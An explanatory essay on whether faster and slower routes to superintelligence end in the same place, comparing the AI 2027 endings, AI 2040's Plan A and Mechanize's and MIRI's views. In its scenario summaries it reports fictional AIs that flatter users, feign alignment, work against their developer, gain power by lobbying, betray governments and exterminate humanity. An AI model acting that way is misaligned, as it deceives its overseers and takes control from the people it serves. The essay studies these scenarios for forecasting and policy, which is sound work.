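# Do faster and slower AI scenarios end in the same place?

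## What speed, scenario and end state mean

Researchers who try to forecast advanced artificial intelligence often write scenarios, step-by-step accounts of how the technology and the world around it might develop. Many scenarios lead up to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, and they differ most visibly in how soon it arrives. Two well-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a world that builds superhuman AI in 2027. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a plan under which governments hold superintelligence back until 2040.

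If superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, the result could be a different world or the same world twelve years later. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the position behind the 2040 plan is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. A critic could agree that superintelligence can't be prevented but doubt that slowing it down would make the world ready. The delay would then give people twelve more years of ordinary life, which is valuable, but lead to the same result. Judging between these views requires knowing what "slower" means, what kind of claim a scenario makes, and what would count as the same result.

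### Three kinds of pace

People who call one AI future faster than another may mean that it has an earlier arrival date, a faster takeoff or faster diffusion. The arrival date is the year in which AI first reaches a stated level of capability. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI then goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the laboratory into the economy and government.

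The usual reason for expecting a short takeoff is the intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows rapidly because AI systems do AI research themselves. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe it roughly as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less.

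Whether that happens depends heavily on the returns to research effort, labelled *r*. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the extra labour and progress fades. At exactly 1 the two effects cancel and the pace holds steady, and progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, drawn from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Values like those would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all of the research and no other bottleneck appeared. Those are big assumptions, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Ord adds a constraint that modellers tend to neglect. Each cycle of the feedback loop takes calendar time, which he calls the generation time, and growth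 cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. At present a single training run can last three months or more.

Writers also measure takeoff from different starting points, which changes how long they estimate it will last. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value), and ends at 100%. His simulations gave a median of about three years for that period, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth over 12.5. His best guess for Bostrom's period was less than a year.

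People can agree on when AI reaches a given capability and still disagree about how fast progress goes afterwards. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra supposes everyone agrees that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. They still expect very different worlds in 2030, because they disagree about how many years of progress, at the old human rate, those fields will make in each calendar year after 2028. On the fast view, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, and then takes months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the same transformation takes years, because the feedback loop also has to run through physical work such as making chips and building machines.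 Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think research might go modestly faster.

Diffusion happens at its own speed because people have to decide to use the technology. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff" and notes that deployment decisions affect impact much more. Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, supply chains have to be built and regulators have to be satisfied. A scenario can also combine a late arrival with extremely fast diffusion. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence comes late, but Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to the plan that the economy would still roughly double every year during the slowdown.

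The three paces can vary separately, but they are correlated. Davidson found that if human-level AI is easier to build, takeoff also tends to be faster, and Cotra expects a slower takeoff to go with a later arrival. A later arrival would probably bring other differences too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* imagines AI research becoming fully automated only in 2045. In that scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, AI is already deeply integrated into the economy, and safety researchers have had twenty more years to think. Some people nonetheless favour an early arrival but fear a fast takeoff. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, OpenAI's strategy assumed that an early arrival followed by a gradual takeoff is the safest route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI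 at about human level across cognitive tasks.

### What a scenario forecast is

Climate research settled its terms for describing the future earlier than AI research did. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines a scenario as a coherent, consistent and plausible description of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. A forecast is the outcome its author considers most likely, and a probabilistic future assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. The report also separates exploratory scenarios, which follow known processes forward, from normative ones, which start from a chosen future and set out the actions needed to reach or avoid it.

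AI scenarios can fit more than one of these categories. *AI 2027* is a scenario also meant as a prediction, since Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and said that their story was not a recommendation. They later added a note that 2027 had been their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, while their medians, the years by which they gave AGI even odds of existing, were somewhat later. A story has to pick one year, so it cannot show that spread as a probability forecast would. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* primarily a recommendation and does not expect governments to adopt it, but it intends the part of the story after adoption as a prediction of what would happen if they did.

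Authors write branches because a single storyline cannot express uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that a scenario by its nature picks one path, and that it is awkward to narrate that something happens "with 38% probability". Several branches cover more of the possibilities. They also let an author keep the same starting point and vary what people do next. *AI 2027* got its two endings this way, with a grim one finished first and a more hopeful alternative then written from roughly the same premises. CFG, a European think tank, also gives each of its AI scenarios more than one ending.

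A scenario doesn't show how likely its outcome is. Superintelligence isn't certain just because both endings of a story contain it, and a story with one good ending and one bad doesn't mean the chance of disaster is 50%. The same AI Futures Project essay warns that people rate easily imagined events as more likely, so writing a scenario out at length can make its authors overconfident in it.

### Four features of an end state

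An end state is the lasting condition that a scenario reaches, as opposed to whatever happens to be going on in its last chapter. How long is lasting? *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) uses a horizon of around a hundred years after the decision in question, and sorts the possible effects into scientific progress, conflict and cooperation, power and inequality, how societies reason, and the values that steer them. For comparing fast and slow scenarios a shorter list will do:

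- **Capability:** what the most advanced machines can do.
- **Control:** who or what decides how those machines act, and whether any person or institution can still correct them or switch them off.
- **Distribution of power:** how widely people, companies and states share whatever influence humans retain.
- **Human welfare:** whether people survive, and whether they live well.

Whether humans keep control depends partly on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or society intend. If AI systems far more capable than people are misaligned, humans may lose control altogether, and Chan and colleagues include the marginalisation or extinction of humanity among the possible results. But successful alignment would not settle how power is distributed. The AI Futures Project expects that if a company racing ahead aligned its AI, a tiny group of people,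 perhaps one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. Nearly everyone else would have no say in what those systems were told to do. Human welfare would also remain uncertain, because whoever commanded the systems might treat the rest of humanity well or badly.

Convergence means that scenarios with different paces reach the same end state. It is full if the scenarios match on all four features and differ only in date, and partial if they match on only some features. A claim of partial convergence conveys little unless it specifies which features match.

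| Feature | Superintelligence in 2028 | Superintelligence in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Machines surpass humans at every cognitive task | Machines surpass humans at every cognitive task |
| Control | The machines pursue goals nobody chose, and nobody can stop them | Public bodies can inspect, correct and shut down the machines |
| Distribution of power | No human group has any | Many governments and companies each hold some |
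| Human welfare | A few thousand people survive | Billions of people live long and comfortable lives |

Whether two scenarios converge depends on how much detail the description of their end states includes. Almost any two futures match if the description is coarse enough, and none do if it covers details such as who was prime minister or which company went bankrupt. "A world with superintelligence" may be a true description of where both the faster and slower scenarios end, but it leaves out what a person living in either world would care about. For full convergence, the two columns of the table would have to match on every row. The claim that a slower scenario reaches the same place "only later" is an argument against bothering with delay only if it means full convergence.

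Professional scenario writers already treat these features separately. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) describes two futures in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI pushes people out of most tasks, many lose their jobs, and the profits largely go abroad. The pair is good evidence that informed people think capability does not determine everything else, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the office designed its scenarios to contrast, gave them no likelihoods and ended them in 2030, long before anything one could call an end state.

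### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path dependent if its result depends on the order of earlier events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) applies the idea to AI, where early choices about system design, training data and whether to release models openly will shape which later paths and risks are possible. If AI development is path dependent in this way, two routes to superintelligence could end differently even though both pass through the same level of capability.

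Lock-in is the extreme case, a state that has become practically impossible to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025) says that path dependence can make an alternative harder to adopt, while lock-in removes the alternative. Advanced AI might produce lock-in by political means. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could be much surer of AI supporters.

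Writers on the question hold four main views. Some think speed affects only when we reach the end state, because the same technical facts and competitive pressures apply at any pace. Others fear that even slow progress without a sudden takeoff ends in humans losing control. Advocates of a slowdown disagree with both groups, arguing that slower progress changes the outcome by giving people time to make AI safer and spread power before anything becomes permanent. Some critics suspect that the scenarios agree because their writers share premises, in which case the agreement reflects those premises and isn't evidence about the future.

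## How the AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios compare

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* together describe three routes to superintelligence: a race, a slowdown of a few months and a planned ten-year delay. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* also worked on *AI 2040*, so the two scenarios probably share most of their assumptions about AI. The stories differ mainly in what companies and governments decide to do. Comparing them is therefore a good way to see whether these forecasters imagine faster and slower routes ending in the same place.

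### AI 2027 up to the vote

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that starts three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain bets on AI systems that speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up progress on algorithms, the methods that turn compute into capable systems. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

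| Date in the story | Newest system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the supply of AI labour because researchers never have enough compute for their experiments. In September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human and already better at AI research than any person. Together they speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only 50. Overall progress speeds up by less, since about half of it normally comes from adding compute, which grows at its usual rate.

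AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it from the previous one, then shortening that time according to how much AI would be helping. The dates are very uncertain. AI 2027 estimates that the events of 2027, in which AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything, could happen up to five times faster or slower.

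In AI 2027, the Chinese government starts to merge its companies' AI research in mid-2026, and its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By August, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. Chinese officials want an arms control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats are unsuccessful.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain's models drift from the goals the company wrote for them. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 flatters its users and is honest only where its trainers can check the answer, but it doesn't work against the company. Agent-4 does work against the company. Its goals are to keep doing AI research and to gain knowledge and influence, and it has no concern for what humans want. AI 2027 attributes this drift to training that mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Only a small part of the training aims at honesty,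 and outside a narrow range of questions the trainers can't tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest.

In AI 2027, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo in October 2027 warning that Agent-4 may be misaligned. The White House and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee, and worried researchers ask it to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would lose a two-month lead over China. The scenario then splits into two endings. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the decision.

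### The race ending

OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but don't solve the problem. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 starts work in November 2027, and by December AI is superintelligent. The Chinese leader, now frightened, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning.

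In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains power without a coup, by giving excellent advice, lobbying well and making itself indispensable to politicians, generals and executives. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the scenario would still be plausible if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The United States and China open special economic zones, where governments waive regulations and AI directs the building of factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and most of their capacity goes into expanding production.

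Both countries soon have many new weapons. In 2029 their AIs propose a peace treaty, under which a single new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It is supposed to look after the interests of both nations, but it actually serves the misaligned AIs that designed it. Life is very good for a while. By the end of 2029 there are cures for most diseases, poverty is gone, and people who no longer work live on a luxurious basic income. Most of them believe that somebody has solved alignment.

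By mid-2030, humans have become an obstacle to Consensus-1's factories, so it kills them with biological weapons. Its robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. By 2035, rings of satellites circle the Sun, and laboratories and datacentres cover the Earth's surface. Human-like creatures engineered by the AI sit in offices all day and approve of everything they see.

### The slowdown ending

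After the opposite vote, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five, and rebuilds its technology to be safer. The first result, Safer-1, is less capable than Agent-4, with a progress multiplier of 20 instead of 70. It is still misaligned, but people can follow its reasoning. By January 2028 the team has used what it learned from Safer-1 to build Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. A new training method gives Safer-2 the goals that the company intended, whereas earlier training only taught models to appear to have them.

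Such a large achievement takes only three months in the story because AI systems do all of the coding and most of the thinking. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI.

OpenBrain can give up some of its progress because the president helps it. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, and by February 2028 it is pulling ahead of DeepCent again. The Chinese suspect that their own models are misaligned too, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they choose an alignment method that takes little time, and it fails.

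Safer-3, the next American system, offers the president three strategies: do nothing, race until the United States can crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. Safer-4, which is superintelligent, follows in April 2028. Some of OpenBrain's alignment researchers beg for more time to check their work but don't get it, because DeepCent is close behind.

Special economic zones open here as well, and in July the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty. China's system, DeepCent-2, secretly betrays its government in return for a share of the resources in space. Another AI, Consensus-1, enforces the treaty. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. After that, a government that wanted to cheat would have to fight most of its own computers, so neither side has to trust the other.

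By 2029 the world has fusion power and cures for many diseases, and poverty has disappeared even from developing countries, although wealth inequality grows enormously. In 2030 a bloodless coup, which the AIs have been planning for years, leads to elections in China. Countries join a world government that the United States controls, and people begin to settle the solar system. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say whether the small committee that controls the AI ever gives up its power.

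### Plan A year by year

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments took no decisive action. AI becomes the central issue of the 2028 US presidential election, and in 2029 the two countries agree to avoid a race. *Executive summary*, a reader's summary of the plan, describes the first step as a temporary pause in AI capabilities research.

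From 2030 to 2035, the agreement limits AI to the level of top human experts. That is enough to transform the economy, which is growing about 85% a year by 2032–33. Governments use a compute trading scheme to cap growth at one doubling a year. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at systems that outperform top experts and are cheaper and faster than people. The number in use doubles once or twice a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The pause lasts until 2040 while researchers work on alignment and safety. Companies then go on to superintelligence.

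*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes how governments auction permits for scarce automation capacity and use the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend, which people without jobs live on. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted by a reader under the AI Futures Project's launch post, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. That is about 70% a year for ten years. Average real wealth grows by about as much, because the population hardly changes and the dividend spreads the gains.

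Two further rules are meant to stop any one company or country from pulling ahead. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier and removes much of the reward for racing in secret. Governments also enter a regime that the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction, a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

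*AI 2040* puts the chance of something like its recommended Plan A happening at only 5–20%, and its predictions for jobs, growth and wealth apply only if that happens. Even then, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes the scenario as one in which America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart it. He recalls Kokotajlo telling him that the plan should serve as a minimum standard, so that anyone who hears a politician's AI proposal can ask where it would lead and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's.

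### What the three stories share

| | Race | Slowdown | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2040 |
| Robot output | A million a month by the end of 2028 | A million a month projected for mid-2028 | Governments limit production |
| US–China settlement | A treaty in 2029 that secretly serves the two countries' AIs | A treaty in July 2028, then a coup in China in 2030 | An agreement in 2029 to slow down, with open research |
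| Employment | By late 2029 most people live on a basic income or pretend to work | From 2029 people live on a basic income or do makeshift government jobs | 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37 |
| Space settlement | Robots spread through the solar system | People settle the solar system from about 2030, and China's AI keeps a share of space | The authors propose rules for space in a separate supplement |
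| Who is in control | Consensus-1 | A committee of executives and officials | Many governments and dozens of companies |
| Human outcome | Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 | Poverty ends, and most people do far better than they expected in 2025 | Average real wealth rises about 200-fold in the 2030s |

The slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, which is much smaller than AI 2027's stated uncertainty about how long the events of 2027 would take. But it triples the time between the vote and superintelligence, from two months to six, at a point when AI can do years of research in a few weeks.

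In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, advanced AI arrives slightly later than in the race ending, but diffusion afterwards is no slower and may be faster. The special economic zones are running by May 2028, and robot output should reach a million a month by the middle of that year, about six months earlier than in the race ending. The treaty also comes sooner.

The two endings of *AI 2027* also describe the same boom, partly in the same sentences. In both, AI systems working for the government handle the loss of jobs "so adroitly that people are happy to be replaced". Growth is "stratospheric", tax revenues rise just as fast, and politicians become unusually generous to people who have lost out. The main difference is the name of the AI, which is Agent-5 in one ending and Safer-4 in the other. *AI 2027* attaches the same appendix on robot factories to both. The authors evidently think superintelligence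 transforms an economy in much the same way whatever its goals are, at least while a misaligned system still finds it useful to keep humans content.

The endings match on capability and, for about two years, on living standards. In late 2029, both worlds look much alike, with peace, plenty and very little work. They differ on control because Agent-5 is misaligned and Safer-4 isn't. As a result, humanity goes extinct in the first ending and prospers in the second.

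In this story, the delay alone would not have produced an aligned AI. DeepCent's AI becomes superintelligent at about the same time as OpenBrain's Safer-4 but is misaligned, because DeepCent spent the winter trying to stay in the race while OpenBrain worked successfully on alignment.

Takeoff is slower in Plan A, as well as later. In AI 2027's race ending, AI overtakes every human researcher in August 2027 and is superintelligent by December. Under Plan A, full automation of AI research would have been possible in 2030, and superintelligence comes ten years after that. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

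Even in the slow scenario, the economy would grow fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the world economy now doubles about every twenty years, but a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. They reason that a robot economy managed by superintelligent AI could copy itself in about a year. Plan A caps growth at close to that rate, one doubling a year. Workers in the slow scenario therefore face a similar upheaval, but it starts a few years later, and more of them have a government that can still respond.

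### What the authors think of their own endings

In the introduction to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says it predicted in *AI 2027* that the race would result in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Extinction is the race ending, and concentration of power is presumably the slowdown ending. In 2025, however, the authors expected most people in the slowdown ending to do very well in the long run, and thought it plausible that the committee holding power would hand it back. On the later, harsher reading, people survive only in the slowdown ending, but most people get no say in their future in either one.

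The slowdown ending of AI 2027 was Kokotajlo and colleagues' best guess at how humanity might "muddle through", with luck, an intense effort on alignment and virtuous people winning the power struggles. They never offered it as a plan. They support the vote to slow down, but they reject many of the other decisions in that branch and think it makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment. They also say that many developers, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like this ending.

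AI 2027 has only two endings, and they differ in both pace and whether alignment is solved, so readers can't separate the effect of going slower from the effect of solving alignment. Readers would learn more from four endings, one for each combination of pace and alignment outcome. One missing ending is a race in which the AI turns out to be aligned. AI 2027 notes in a footnote that most AI companies are arguably counting on this. The other is a slowdown in which the safety team makes a mistake it can't see, which some OpenBrain researchers fear when Safer-4 arrives.

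Kokotajlo and colleagues also used different methods to write the two endings of AI 2027. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular result in mind. They say the slowdown ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The slowdown ending shows that they could find a path to a good outcome, but this method supports a forecast less well than the one they used for the race ending.

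A reader named Tóth Csaba raised a more political objection to Plan A in a comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post. He argues that the plan leaves out the obvious possibility that the US government takes over the AI companies. He points out that voters dislike the companies and that the legal powers already exist. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* already included a mild version of such a takeover.

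Both endings of *AI 2027* also assume that one American company dominates. At the start of 2026, several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore rewrites the story to give OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which enter 2027 only one month behind it. The new version also differs from the slowdown ending in how it treats OpenBrain's decision to shut down Agent-4.

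According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, the story ends with a superintelligence, again called Consensus-1, ruling the Earth and enforcing a treaty over the resources of space. Agent-4 may use no more than 25% of them and another AI, Deep-2, no more than 50%. Humans share out the rest, for example by letting companies buy the right to mine asteroids. This is a third kind of ending, neither extinction nor American rule. If changing the number of competitors can produce it, then the end state depends on more than pace.

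### How AI 2027's dates have held up

*AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving in December 2027. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published 15 months later, has it arriving in 2030 if nobody intervenes. The default date slipped by more than two years in those 15 months, which suggests that the group now expects slower progress than its first scenario showed.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of year. AI 2027 used its authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their median estimate, and AI 2040 also needed a definite timeline for its story. The AI Futures Project still says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. Counted from July 2026, that range begins in 2027.

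Events so far can test only the less controversial part of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecasts through 2026 rest heavily on extending existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 onwards, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which they consider much harder to predict, and on what goals the resulting systems acquire. The race and slowdown endings split in that later part, so even if every forecast up to late 2026 proved correct, that would help little in choosing between them.

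## The view that speed changes the date and not the destination

Two groups that disagree about almost everything else in AI agree that slower progress would mostly delay the outcome rather than change it. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the entire economy, think machines will end up doing all human work whatever anyone decides, and they welcome this. Several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, think superintelligence will kill everyone whenever somebody builds it. Mechanize's argument is mainly about what machines will be able to do, and MIRI's is mainly about who will control them, so a reader could accept either without the other.

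### Technology as something people discover

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, which delay the water, but it reaches the valley floor anyway. Their argument has four premises:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, and people tend to find the next one soon after it becomes possible.
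2. Humanity can't permanently give up a technology that brings large, quick advantages and has no good substitute.
3. AI that replaces workers will bring such advantages, and AI that only assists them won't be able to compete.
4. A fully automated economy will be so good for people that it should come sooner.

They rely heavily on simultaneous invention to support the first premise. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in February 1876. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, adds that at least three other people had built working telephones years earlier, and that telephone lines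 would have covered the countryside whichever man's company put them up. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought this pattern was normal and that a discovery made only once was the exception that needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough compute to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors matter less than their biographers think. If Bell had given up, people would have had telephones at about the same time. It is weaker evidence that the whole course of technology is fixed, because a list of things that two people invented leaves out whatever nobody invented, which may be a great deal. The essay *Are Technologies Inevitable* argues that new technologies are largely combinations of old ones, that the number of possible combinations is enormous,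 and that people have explored them haphazardly. It adds that a few of the options people do find get an early lead, often by accident, and keep it. The essay also says this argument can go too far and sets out some limits to it.

Barnett and colleagues also cite evidence from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years. They nonetheless had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that problems often have only one efficient solution.

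Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, disputes this with the same example in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He also cites a Greek mechanical computer from the second century BC, which nobody matched until at least the fourteenth century AD, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost for nearly two thousand years.

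These cases are a serious problem for the strongest version of the claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". They are less of a problem for the idea of a common destination, since wheels are now common in Mexico. Drago anticipates this answer and fairly objects that a prediction with no deadline can never fail. But while a society without rivals can ignore a useful invention for centuries, AI companies watch each other closely and hire each other's staff. A deadline of a few decades would be reasonable for them and would make the prediction testable.

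Nuclear power looks like a counterexample to the second premise, since regulation nearly ended it in the United States. Barnett and colleagues answer that coal, oil and gas do much the same job at a similar price, so the country lost little by giving it up. Nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, were built by many countries. They admit that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They also concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology that brings overwhelming advantages, though not go without it for good. They therefore accept that the pace of AI is partly a choice.

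The third premise rests on an argument about competition. A firm that cleans rooms could give its human cleaners better tools, but it would still need a person in every room. If it builds a robot that can do the whole job, it can make a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of nearly every job, and that countries which refuse to automate will fall far behind. Drago's best reply is that people will pay for tools that keep them employable, but only while they still have wages to spend. If automation removes enough jobs first, the market for those tools could disappear. On his account, which kind of AI wins depends partly on which gets established early.

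The fourth premise has the least support. Barnett and colleagues mention medical cures, longer lives, relief from chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts much of their view of technology and calls himself a technodeterminist by most people's standards, but complains that they give a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence that the automated world will be good. Without that evidence, their other premises don't favour speed, because someone who believed that the automated world was inevitable but dreadful would want it to arrive as late as possible.

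The essay ends with a job advertisement, which Drago wrongly thinks undermines its claim of inevitability, since nobody should need to recruit for something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues believe that people can change the date and that an earlier date is better, so hiring engineers to bring it forward is consistent with the rest of their argument.

### An older and weaker claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more modest prediction in 2009, which he called the technological completion conjecture. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, says that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not cease".

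The conjecture doesn't specify an order of inventions, so the unused Aztec wheel is no objection to it. It also doesn't specify when the capabilities will arrive, who will own them, or what the owners will do with them. This makes it easier to believe than the Mechanize argument but much less informative. If superintelligence is physically possible and counts as a basic capability, the conjecture gives some reason to expect it both in a world that races and in one that waits until 2040.

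Bostrom's conjecture applies only if development efforts continue, so a person could accept it and still campaign to stop AI development permanently. Barnett and colleagues think competition guarantees that these efforts will continue.

### An end that is easier to predict than the route

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want that kind of stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict how the development of superintelligence will end, but not when or how it will happen. Their introduction explains why they think this is possible with two examples, which Quirk quotes with approval in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* Anyone can predict that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, and that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will be ten minutes later. In such cases,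 they write, "we know where almost all paths lead".

An ice cube melts because nearly every way its molecules can move ends with liquid water, and physicists understand why. To justify the comparison, Yudkowsky and Soares need a reason to think that nearly every way of developing AI ends with human extinction. Their argument first requires AI to reach superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction to the subject, starts from the fact that the leading companies openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can.

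Yudkowsky and Soares's argument then requires the resulting system to be hostile or indifferent to people. As a critical review in Lawfare describes it, their case for this starts with training. A chess program such as Stockfish protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares are content to call that wanting to win. In their view, training any system to succeed therefore gives it something like wants, but these may not be the ones its developers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and their descendants crave ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to have similar difficulty steering the goals of a superintelligence. If its goals were even somewhat wrong, they argue, it would have no reason to leave people the resources they need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

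On this view, building superintelligence a few years later doesn't improve everyone's odds of survival, but not building it does. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a halt to change the outcome and don't expect much from a delay. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, describes their book as an extreme proposal to outlaw AI progress and says they think AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence. A ban would be pointless if they believed that, but they think disaster is inevitable only if the work continues.

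Lottery odds are fixed, but the chance of aligning an AI might not be, which weakens the comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares warn only about superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. If researchers spent a long delay learning how to control an AI's goals, that warning would eventually no longer apply. The claim that delay doesn't help is therefore a prediction that people will spend the extra time continuing their present work.

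Max Harms, also of MIRI, applied similar reasoning to the AI Futures Project's scenario in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, part of a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves. People still lose control of the planet in his version, but several American companies are nearly tied, secrecy is weaker, there is a public argument over whether AIs are people, and China quite possibly blockades Taiwan. His most likely year for humans losing control is 2028 instead of late 2027, a difference he says hardly matters. He also doubts the final massacre, because he thinks a superintelligence could simply domesticate people or get rid of them by more ordinary means.

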